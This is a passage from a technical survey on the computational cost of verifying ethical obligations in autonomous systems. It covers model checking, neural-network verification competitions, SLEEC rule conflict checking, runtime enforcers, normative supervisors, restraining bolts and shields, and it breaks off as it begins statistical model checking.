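| 12 | about 244 million | 4 minutes |
| 16 | about 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 42 hours |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3 years |

A microsecond is an optimistic estimate, since even a tiny automaton with |T| = 100 has |T|² = 10,000. For a controller that acts ten times a second, twenty steps cover only two seconds of driving. This is a particular problem for ethical obligations, because the duties that apply after a breach are conditional.

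### Costs that a better algorithm removes

The factor σ^τ comes from an upper bound on one algorithm, and a different algorithm can largely avoid it. Take the condition "the drone crosses the playground within 20 steps". Tracking it requires storing only how many steps have passed and whether the crossing has happened, which takes 22 states. If this small monitor runs alongside the drone's automaton, the combined model is at most 22 times as large as the original, and each execution is labeled by whether it met the condition. The algorithm can then search for the best and worst values among the executions with the right label, without listing 5²⁰ of them. The worst case is still bad because a condition that depends on a complicated pattern of events may need a huge monitor, but a long horizon alone does not require one.

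Some conditions, such as "no collision ever happens" in the highway study, have no time horizon, because a cruising car can crash at any later step. The duty tested in that study failed regardless of the horizon.

The cost c has a similar problem. When the value of an execution is its smallest weight, such as the shortest time to collision, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas examine every simple loop in the automaton. For a ring road with 30 junctions and two lanes from each junction to the next, an automaton with one state for each junction and each lane has 90 states and 120 transitions. But it has 2³⁰ simple loops, more than a billion, because the car can choose either lane 30 times.

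The highest and lowest values can be found without listing every execution. To check whether some execution keeps the time to collision at three seconds or more, an algorithm deletes every transition with a lower weight and searches what is left for a loop that the car can reach. This takes one pass over the graph. The 120 transitions have at most 120 different weights, so a binary search over them finds the highest value in about seven passes. The lowest value is just the smallest weight on any transition that the car can reach, provided that the car can always continue from there.

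The probabilistic successor of this logic is easier to check because its formulas are in PCTL, for which the work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a checker for its strategic obligations, which concern a whole policy instead of a single action. The checker computes an optimal policy, deletes all other actions and runs Storm, a probabilistic model checker, on the remaining model. When several policies are optimal, it tests only one. Testing them all could be infeasible, because 30 states with two equally good actions each give over a billion policies. But an engineer could leave all the optimal actions in the model and use Storm to compute the worst-case probability over the remaining choices in one check.

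With these repairs, checking whether a single agent has an obligation takes about as much computation as running ordinary model checking once for each action. The obligation itself adds little computation, so the remaining obstacle is |T|, the size of the model.

### Agents and dimensions multiply

Suppose ten cars share a stretch of road and we model each one as an automaton with ten states. The joint model has 10¹⁰ states. A computer that stores one bit per state, to mark the ones it has visited, needs 1.25 gigabytes, which any laptop has. With twenty cars, it would need 12.5 billion gigabytes.

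The transitions multiply too. If every car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, ten cars have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint moves in each state, and the joint model has about 6 × 10¹⁴ transitions. σ also rises from 3 to 59,049, so unrolling a conditional duty for four steps would produce about 10¹⁹ executions.

A car rarely interacts with nine others at once, but even four cars can have billions of joint states when the model includes their positions and speeds. With ten states per car, which leaves out that information, four cars have only 10,000 joint states. With three lanes, twenty positions and five speeds, each car has 300 states, and four cars have 8.1 billion joint states.

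Each continuous variable multiplies the number of states, as each agent does. The largest model on which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked obligations describes a cart that balances a pole. It has 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over 3 million transitions. They compiled the states from recorded trajectories, but a regular grid would have a similar number. Fifteen values for each of the four variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) give 15⁴ = 50,625 states.

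A quadrotor drone has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. If each variable can take fifteen values, the drone has about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ states. Each of the cart's obligations took 20 to 25 seconds to check. At the same speed per state, each of the drone's would take over 1,600 years.

Fifteen values is also very coarse. It divides a delivery area 1.5 kilometres wide into cells 100 metres wide, which are too large to distinguish a playground from the street beside it. Halving the width of the cells in all twelve dimensions multiplies the number of states by 4,096.

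### Continuous motion

Even a very fine grid isn't a proof, because the drone also moves between the grid points. The standard exact model is a hybrid automaton, in which each state has its own differential equations and the system jumps to another state when a condition is met. Girault's highway controller was a hybrid automaton before Shea-Blymyer and Abbas redrew it.

Whether a hybrid automaton can ever reach a given state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that this holds even for quite simple kinds of hybrid automata. This is because a continuous variable can store a whole number n of any size as the value 1/2ⁿ. Halving the variable adds one to n, and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters and a finite set of instructions can imitate any computer program. An algorithm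 that decided reachability would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. The construction needs infinite precision, and no physical drone stores information in the thousandth decimal place of its altitude. Some restricted classes are also decidable, such as timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks running at the same speed. For a drone with real aerodynamics, though, engineers have to use methods that sometimes return "unknown".

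Most of these methods compute an enclosure, a region certain to contain every state the system can reach. The tool starts with a region that contains every possible starting state and computes the enclosure one short time step at a time. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does, either the system is unsafe or the enclosure is too large. The excess builds up from step to step. Cutting the starting region into pieces and following each one separately keeps the enclosure tight, but ten cuts in each of twelve variables would produce over a trillion pieces.

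Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition to verify cyber-physical systems controlled by neural networks. It tested four tools on twelve problems. In one, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds. All four tools did so, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, though the fastest treated the controller as acting continuously rather than ten times a second. The proof covers only a narrow range of driving conditions, because the two cars' starting speeds were known to within 0.2 units.

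The quadrotor problem has twelve variables, and the task is to prove that the drone settles at the right altitude within five seconds. The tool CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach failed on the full starting region but succeeded on one that was one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

No tool solved a problem in which one spacecraft docks with another, although it has only four variables and simple dynamics. The difficulty is the specification, a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed enclosure of the reachable states grew explosively. This is worrying for ethical obligations, because a rule such as "the nearer you are to people, the slower you go" also sets a speed limit that falls with distance.

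Sasaki and colleagues reused the problems from 2025, and the lists of solved and unsolved cases hardly changed. JuliaReach became much faster on several problems, cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but most other times stayed about the same. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. These contests barely test the difficulty of switching between modes. Only two of the seven problems in a companion *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics have some hybrid behaviour.

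One result suggests that changing how a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. Two controllers steered the same robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the other on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two modes. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰, and each combination has its own linear formula. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every network, and such a method could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems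 quickly.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark in which verifying a neural network amounts to solving a logic puzzle. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, in which the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. He turned each puzzle into a ReLU network with one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold, and another rises above zero if any input lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that decides whether some input brings the first output to 1 and keeps the second at zero has therefore solved the puzzle.

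Three tools gave an answer for all 100 puzzles, although half had no solution and the largest had 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and random puzzles of this size are evidently far from it. The same competition includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question.

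The number of parameters is a surprisingly poor guide to difficulty:

| Problem | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers, image classifiers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 125 of 200 |
| Quadrotor with a neural controller | 12 variables, 3 layers of 64 neurons | proved by two of four tools |
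| Spacecraft docking with a neural controller | 4 variables, 2 layers of 256 neurons | unsolved |

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, answered every question about the largest network, VGG16, but failed on over a third of the questions about transformers some 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The comparison is not quite fair, because the transformer benchmark excluded images that a simple method could already verify, while some of the VGG16 questions allowed only one pixel to change.

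Some tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. NNV, for example, included a method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. On another set of 200 image questions, NNV reported that the networks' answers were safe on 190, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 questions. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's answers in the main track as incorrect.

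All these image questions concern a single use of an isolated network, and most are about whether a slight change to one picture can change its classification. A controller uses its network again at every step, and its output at one step affects its input at the next, which is why the competition with control loops still uses networks of a thousand neurons. Verifying a duty about playgrounds would require both kinds of proof together, for a network that recognises playgrounds and a control loop that steers away from them.

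### Which remedies work for an "ought"

Researchers have worked to reduce state explosion for decades. One of their main methods is symbolic representation, which describes a set of states with a formula instead of a list. If one of each car's ten states is a crash, the formula "car 1 has not crashed" describes nine billion of the ten billion joint states. A symbolic model checker computes with such formulas directly. The formulas can also become very large, but they often stay small.

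Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the symbolic checker nuXmv for the temporal formulas, but their program first stores the automaton as an explicit graph and computes the values of the actions on it. With 10¹⁰ states, the program would run out of memory before nuXmv started. This memory problem can be fixed when the value of an execution is its smallest weight. For example, the highest value is at least three seconds exactly when the formula "on some path, the weight is always at least three seconds" is true, and a symbolic checker can test that formula. Discounted sums are harder because nearly every state may have a different value, and a formula that had to list billions of different numbers would save no memory.

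Symmetry helps when the agents are interchangeable. If it doesn't matter which car is in which state, the model only has to record how many cars are in each. For ten cars with ten states each, this reduces 10¹⁰ joint states to 92,378. Checking one car's obligations makes the reduction slightly smaller, because that car has to be modelled separately. Treating the other nine as interchangeable gives 486,200 states, which is still small. The values have to be symmetric too. An impartial value function, which counts an injury equally whoever suffers it, meets this condition. A duty towards one particular person, such as a care robot's patient, means modelling that person separately.

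Abstraction works in only one direction. Safety engineers favour abstractions that allow more behaviour than the real system, because if nothing bad happens in the model, nothing bad happens in the system. Similarly, under the published algorithm, a duty that holds in such a model also holds in the real system, provided the model contains all of the agent's actions. Extra executions can only widen the interval between an action's worst and best values, so the algorithm discards fewer actions, and each remaining action must guarantee the outcome over more executions.

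But if the cautious model lacks the duty, the real system may still have it. A single short flight worth 7.5 was enough to remove the sheltered drone's duty to avoid the playground. If a crude wind model allows an impossible flight of this kind, the model will lack the duty even though the real drone has it. A cautious abstraction can therefore also contain permissions that the real system doesn't have.

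Leaving out one of the agent's own actions is worse, because it can create a false duty. Suppose the drone could also cross the playground high enough to endanger nobody, and that this is worth 9 or 10. Crossing at that height is then the best action, so the duty to avoid the playground disappears. A modeller who forgot this option would "prove" a duty that doesn't exist. An ordinary safety check of a fixed controller doesn't have this problem, because its result doesn't depend on actions the controller never takes.

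Another approach avoids the state model. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives algorithms that search for proofs from a list of obligations and facts. They can work out an agent's duties, test whether a proposed choice complies with them, and decide whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. The amount of computation depends on the formulas rather than on billions of states. However, someone has to supply the facts, including what each action will bring about. For a drone in a crosswind, those are the facts the large model was meant to provide. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect deployed systems to use both theorem proving and model checking.

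### What the other agents can do

The simplest way to model other drivers is to assume that they may do anything. This is a cautious abstraction in the sense above and adds hardly any states, but it removes almost every interesting duty, as happened in the first highway automaton. To restore those duties, a modeller has to specify what the other drivers will and won't do, and each detail adds states. Safety checking involves a similar trade-off, but it is more severe for an "ought" because the other drivers affect both what an action guarantees and which actions are best.

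An exact test of dominance also takes more computation than the published algorithm's shortcut of comparing intervals, because it goes through each case of what the others might do. With nine other cars and three actions each, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 cases at a single moment. Group duties, like avoiding collisions, increase the computation further, since ten cars can form 1,023 different groups.

Results on a related logic show which parts of this are hard. Alternating-time Temporal Logic expresses what a group of agents can force to happen, whatever the other agents do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends it with operators that grant actions to agents or take them away, and taking an action away is one way to model a prohibition. In the paper's example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient and should keep it off a warm balcony. They can only move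 the tank by going the same way, and one of them can't turn right, so their only route crosses the balcony. Letting that robot turn right and forbidding the other to go left until they reach the patient solves the problem.

Galimullin and colleagues prove that checking a given set of changes like this takes polynomial time, but finding a set of limited size that achieves a goal is NP-complete. Testing a rule is therefore much easier than designing one. If the robots are also uncertain about where they are, even the check becomes harder than NP, unless some widely doubted equalities in complexity theory hold. The polynomial bound is relative to the size of a table that lists the outcome of every joint action. For ten agents with three actions each, that table has 59,049 entries per state before the check begins. The logic doesn't represent values, so it covers what agents can do but not what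 they ought to do.

The most powerful remedy for many agents is assume-guarantee reasoning, which avoids building the joint model. An engineer proves that each car meets a guarantee, such as leaving enough room, as long as its neighbours have met theirs so far. If every car passes, no collision can happen, because some car would have to be the first to violate its guarantee, and the proofs rule that out. For ten cars with ten states each, if five states are enough to describe what a car may assume about its neighbours, ten checks of 50 states each replace one check of 10¹⁰ states.

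Obligations are hard to verify by modelling each car separately, because the values may not divide between cars. The harm of a collision, for example, does not belong to any single car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the modeller to decide how to combine the weights of several automata, but if the total depends on joint outcomes, the cars must be modelled together.

The other obstacle is logical. On the highway, the car had a duty not to collide in the next step only because the model assumed that the other driver would usually avoid a crash. Justifying that assumption requires establishing that the other car will in fact yield, either by verifying its driving software or by installing something that makes it yield. Showing that it ought to yield isn't enough, because agents sometimes fail to do what they ought to do, so duties can't be combined in the way that guarantees about behaviour can.

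## The case for enforcing obligations while the system runs

A manufacturer who can't prove that the other car will yield could install a component that makes it yield. The component only has to consider the situation the car is in, not every situation it might reach. Even the coarse model of a quadrotor has over 10¹⁴ states, but a drone making ten decisions a second passes through at most 18,000 of them in a half-hour flight.

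Enforcement has other advantages over a proof before deployment. The enforcer handles only sensor readings and proposed actions, so it works the same way whether the planner is hand-written or a huge neural network. It responds to the actual wind and the actual driver in the next lane, while a model contains only assumptions about them. Duties that apply after a breach no longer take so much work to handle, because nobody has to list every way the breach could happen. An enforcer also makes the system comply, while the Oregon checker establishes only that the system has a duty. And when a law or a patient's wishes change, an engineer can edit a rule without changing the rest of the machine.

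### A rule and its exceptions

Much of this work uses SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which take the form "when X then Y unless Z". In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues at the University of York published a method for writing these rules, designed to let lawyers, ethicists and doctors take part. Their standard example is a nursing home robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed. In that case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

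Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated such rules into ordinary propositional logic. The awkward word is "unless". It is tempting to read "A unless B" as "A exactly when not B", but "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she might join remotely from Rome. Troquard and colleagues therefore read it as "if not B, then A", and let the words "in which case" settle what happens when B is true. The curtain rule becomes three statements:

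- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

Exactly one of these applies to any request, so a robot that has all the readings only has to check them in turn. Deciding whether a set of rules entails an obligation is much harder in general. Troquard and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But that difficulty arises only when conditions are unknown or obligations are complicated, so it doesn't affect a robot with complete readings and simple commands.

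### Finding conflicts before the robot does

Rules that are sensible individually can conflict. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give two rules for a home-care robot. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor and the user doesn't agree to a call, it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the robot finds the user on the floor at noon, the user refuses a call, and the alarm sounds at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 but may not call until 12:04. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the alarm's two-minute window always outlasts it.

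Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that looks for five kinds of fault:

- a rule that nobody can ever trigger without breaking some rule;
- a rule that conflicts with others only in particular situations, like the smoke alarm;
- a redundant rule, which the others already imply;
- a rule set so strict that the robot can't do its job;
- a rule set so loose that the robot can obey all of it and still do harm.

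The tool uses a method from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024), which turns each rule into a logical formula about events and their times. "When the user asks, open the curtains within 30 minutes" becomes "for every request at time t, there is an opening between t and t + 30". To test whether a rule is redundant, a solver searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all the other rules but breaks this one. If none exists, the rule is redundant. To test for looseness, the solver searches for a sequence that satisfies every rule but still contains the harm.

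Situational conflicts are harder because the solver must find a moment from which every continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues search instead for a required response that other obligations already block. Every conflict found this way is real, but the search can miss some that arise through longer chains of rules.

The solver handles only the events and readings that the rules mention, not the robot's motors, its position or the layout of the room. Checking a rule therefore takes the same amount of computation for a humanoid as for a wheeled trolley.

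Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine projects, from a forest-protection agent to a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written 233 rules for these projects and reviewed them by hand. The tool still found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive strictness and 38 genuine gaps that could allow harm, with gaps in all nine projects. It took less than 50 seconds per project on a laptop. The number of rules did not predict the time well. A robot that dresses people, with 31 rules and 39 exceptions, took about 20 seconds, while a health monitor with 29 rules and only 4 exceptions took 46.

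In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) instead translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a language for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one second. Two rules conflict if their processes can get stuck when run side by side. The tool skips pairs of rules that share no capabilities, because they can't conflict. For 21 rules, it had to check only 49 of the 210 possible pairs.

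The time needed to check the rules depends on the length of their deadlines as well as the number of rules. When Getir Yaman and colleagues repeated the check with every deadline stretched, the time rose steeply, because every reading, such as the room temperature or the user's distress, may take any of its values in each second. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check for 21 rules didn't finish within six hours. This is also state explosion, but it comes from the contents of the rules instead of the robot's motion. A coarser clock would help where all the deadlines are multiples of, say, 30 seconds.

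| Task | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LEGOS-SLEEC, all five faults | 15 to 39 | 20 to 49 seconds |
| tock-CSP, conflicts and redundancies | 5 to 21 | up to 38 minutes |
| The same, deadlines four times as long | 5 to 21 | up to 5.3 hours |
| tock-CSP, a dressing robot's control design against its rules | 4 | 14 minutes |

The task in the last row differs from the others because it involves checking whether a particular design obeys the rules, so it has to account for the system's own states. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect this check to become infeasible for some large designs. Runtime enforcement is meant to make it unnecessary.

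### From a rule to a robot's next action

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. One of its nine rules covers training sessions. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks how the patient wants to continue, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

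The enforcer runs in a loop:

1. A monitor collects the robot's sensor data and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. A count of repetitions becomes "fewer than expected", and a room at 26 °C or above becomes "too warm".
2. When a condition changes, the monitor notifies the enforcer.
3. The enforcer passes the conditions to a simulator, which runs the rule set as an abstract state machine, a program made of statements like "if these conditions hold, set these obligations".
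4. The simulator returns the obligations that now apply, such as "encourage the patient".
5. An executor translates them into tasks, and the robot's own task manager carries these out ahead of anything it had planned.

The rules are stored in a separate file, and an operator can upload a new version while the robot is working. Nobody has to change the planner or retrain anything.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and the enforcer returned the expected obligation in every one. The enforcer took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds, and passing messages between programs took the rest. A care robot hardly moves in 76 milliseconds, but a car at highway speed covers more than two metres. In larger synthetic rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, where a clause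 is a base rule or one of its exceptions. Sets of about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds, and the nine care rules have only 23 clauses.

A program supplied the conditions directly in the tests, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the robot can tell that a patient is in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated only the exercise rule on the real humanoid. Their prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't enforce the one-minute rest or a deadline for calling help.

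The mealtime rule has a more serious problem. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. The rule then lists three exceptions in order: if the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them; if they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse; and if they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. The enforcer's code applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also hold, so a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets a reminder to eat, and the robot sends no alert under this rule. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception whose condition is true applies, so the nurse would get the alert.

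De Sanctis and colleagues intended the nesting in the exercise rule, where it makes the robot's response proportionate. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software. At mealtimes, however, the nesting looks like a mistake. Four researchers who work on SLEEC rules had reviewed the set, and the 750 tests couldn't reveal the problem because their expected answers were based on the same reading of the rules as the code.

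### Supervisors and restraining bolts

An agent trained by reinforcement learning is harder to steer than a care robot with scripted tasks, because it has no list of tasks to override, only a value for every action in every state. Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori (2021) added a "normative supervisor" to such agents. At each step, the supervisor encodes the current situation and the norms as a theory in defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can defeat weaker ones. A theorem prover works out which actions comply, and the agent takes the compliant action with the highest value. If no action complies, the supervisor selects the least bad one. They demonstrated the supervisor on Pac-Man, with a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts.

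The supervisor needs no retraining when norms change, because it never alters what the agent has learned. This is also its weakness, since an agent trained without the norm has no incentive to avoid corridors where ghosts will block both ends.

Neufeld's remedy was to bring the supervisor into training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the theorem prover determines when the agent is punished, and the agent learns about violations separately from its ordinary reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates the method with the fence that must be white. A definition in the norm base states that a red fence isn't a white one, so a state labeled "fence" and "red fence" counts as a violation. The agent keeps one estimate of future reward and another of future violations. When it acts, it narrows its options by one estimate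 and then by the other, using a threshold for what counts as good enough. If violations come first, no amount of reward can justify exceeding the threshold. Because the estimate covers future violations, the agent can learn to avoid the corridor. But the estimate is specific to particular norms, so new norms require new training.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from the science fiction device that keeps robots obedient, and treats obedience as a learning problem. The agent has its own sensors and goals, while an outside authority writes rules in temporal logic about features that the agent may not perceive. For example, a rule might require a drone that has crossed a playground to sound its siren afterwards. A small automaton tracks whether the drone has crossed and whether the siren has followed. The learning algorithm adds the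 automaton's state to the drone's own and gives extra reward for satisfying the rule. The drone then learns to conform "as much as possible", in the paper's words, but compliance is not guaranteed, because the best policy breaks the rule whenever doing so earns more total reward than following it.

Neufeld and colleagues adapted the bolts to norms, with penalties for violations, but had to set the penalty sizes by trial and error. In 2025 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan introduced an ordered version that treats each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm chooses the weights so that a less important norm can't outweigh a more important one, and they prove that the resulting policy minimises violations. This version also supports updates to the norms, though an agent still needs experience of an entirely new norm before it can learn useful values for it.

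### Shields

A shield blocks, while the system runs, any action that would violate a specification. Unlike a simple filter, it relies on a calculation made beforehand on a model of the environment. The designer marks the forbidden states, then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. During the run, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. This guarantees compliance for the whole run, provided that the model includes everything the environment can do. Like the supervisor, a shield can be added to a finished agent, and a change of norms requires recomputing the shield but not retraining the agent.

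This shield is useless for the hospital drone in its original form. Both routes might lead over the playground, so the depot itself is marked and no action remains. Adding the action "stay in the depot" makes things slightly worse, because the shield would then allow only that action, and the drone would keep its duty but never deliver anything.

Probabilistic shields, which Nils Jansen and colleagues described in 2020, avoid this. They compute how likely a violation is after each action if the system then behaves as safely as it can. For the drone, the probability is 0.2 on the short route and 0.02 on the long one. A shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the short route but lets the drone fly the long one.

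| Mechanism | Guarantee | When norms change |
|---|---|---|
| SLEEC enforcer | The response that the rules require for the sensed conditions | Upload new rules |
| Normative supervisor | A compliant action if one is available now, otherwise the least bad | Edit the norms |
| Separate estimate of violations | Few expected violations, if learning has succeeded | Retrain |
| Restraining bolt | The best total of mission and bolt reward, if learning has succeeded | Retrain |
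| Ordered restraining bolt | Fewest violations in order of priority, if learning has succeeded | Adjust weights, retrain for new norms |
| Shield | No violations, or a bounded risk, if the model is right | Recompute the shield |

### Choosing the lesser violation

Sometimes every action risks violating an obligation, and the system also lacks some of the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the example of a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles, and violating it carries a penalty of 1. Another forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, and violating it carries a penalty of 2. The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, the penalty is 2 for moving right and 1 for staying put, so the car stays put. If there was no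 cyclist, moving right would have been the better choice because it would have violated neither norm.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that under certain conditions, a computer can translate such a choice into weighted MaxSAT in polynomial time. A weighted MaxSAT problem has hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and soft constraints, which a solution may break. Each soft constraint has a weight, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total weight of broken constraints. The translation creates one true-or-false variable for each decision and one for each norm. Hard constraints make a norm's variable true exactly when the decision violates that norm. Each norm also has a soft constraint, which carries the norm's weight and is satisfied when the variable is false. The solver's solution therefore gives the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms.

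The theorem has three conditions. First, every available decision must be consistent with the description of the situation. Second, each norm must be "local", meaning that the agent knows whether the norm exists and whether its own choice would satisfy it, and that the norm's condition refers only to the agent's beliefs. These two conditions are enough to find the best decision according to the agent's beliefs. The third condition, that those beliefs are true, is needed for that decision to actually be the best one.

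The emergency-vehicle norms aren't local, because they depend on whether a cyclist is really there. Engesser and Ciabattoni reword them so that the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. A car that can't rule out a cyclist can now stay put without violating either norm, which removes the conflict, but the ambulance is still stuck behind the car. The problem has moved from the car's choice to its perception, and a car whose sensors could never rule out a cyclist would never have to make way. A designer who writes norms this way also needs to give the car a duty to find out whether a cyclist is there.

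The translation takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting MaxSAT problem is NP-hard. Modern solvers still handle many large instances, and a car with ten yes-or-no choices has only 1,024 combinations. Engesser and Ciabattoni haven't yet implemented or timed the translation. More importantly, it covers only a single decision and leaves out what that decision will make possible or impossible later.

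### The trap one step ahead

Suppose the drone is flying into a headwind and its battery is draining. It obeys all its rules at every step, so a monitor that checks only the current step detects no violation. Eventually the battery is so low that the drone must either cross the playground or come down on a busy road, and both are violations. Ten minutes earlier, the monitor had allowed the decision that led to this. MaxSAT or a supervisor can now pick the lesser violation, but neither could have prevented the situation.

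The missing property is what De Sanctis and colleagues call being "ethics enforceable", which means that after any change of state, there are obligations that lead the system back to acceptable behaviour. Because this must hold for every state the system can reach, establishing it takes the kind of exhaustive search that runtime enforcement was supposed to avoid, and 750 random tests don't replace that search. A shield does look ahead, but it needs a model to do so, which brings back state explosion and the question of whether the model is right.

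Defenders of shields can answer that a shield's model is much smaller because it can leave out the mission, the learned controller and most of the physics. For the playground rule, a grid of 100 by 100 positions with fifteen battery levels has 150,000 states. Over a delivery area 1.5 kilometres wide, each cell is 15 metres across, small enough to tell a playground from a street. For a prohibition, the model can also safely overestimate how far the wind can carry the drone, although this blocks some harmless flights. This is a good reply for one drone and one rule, but each further aircraft the rule must take into account multiplies the number of states.

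A shield can also look ahead from only the current state while the system runs. If each step allows three actions with three possible outcomes each, looking five steps ahead means examining at most 59,049 futures, however many states the full model has. Looking ten steps ahead means examining up to about 3.5 billion. Such a search would catch the drone's mistake in the last few seconds but not ten minutes earlier, unless each step represents a minute or more.

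The most convincing reply is to ensure that the system always has a safe fallback. Control engineers have long paired a complicated controller with a simple, trusted one that can take over, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture. Before each action, the monitor checks only whether the drone could still reach a safe landing site afterwards. If it could, the drone proceeds; if not, it lands immediately, which the previous check has shown to be possible. A one-step check therefore protects the whole flight, and only the landing manoeuvre needs a proof in advance. However, this approach works only if a harmless fallback exists. A car can't safely stop in the fast lane, and a drone that lands in a field fails the patient waiting for its package.

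The care robot can carry out most of the responses in its nine rules, such as greeting, explaining, closing a door or alerting a nurse, from almost any state it gets into, so a monitor that checks only the current state is nearly enough for them. Such a monitor may not be enough to keep the drone away from a playground, because the drone's ability to stay away may depend on a route it chose before take-off.

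## The case for statistical guarantees from data

An engineer can check whether the drone's route keeps it away from the playground by simulating many whole flights and counting those that cross the playground. She doesn't need to build a model of 10¹⁴ states. The number of flights she needs doesn't depend on how many variables the simulator tracks or how large the drone's neural networks are, just as a pollster needs about as many respondents for a country as for a city.

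In statistical model checking, a program repeatedly simulates a run of the system and records a 1 if the run satisfies the formula or a 0 if it doesn't. The fraction of ones estimates the probability that the system satisfies the formula. Because the program needs only the record of each run, the system can be a black box. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) addresses this case, in which the checker can't see or change the system's internal state and can only feed it inputs and observe the result. A fleet of vehicles on real roads produces the same kind of records.

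### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability that the drone crosses the playground, and p̂ the fraction of crossings in n independent runs. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

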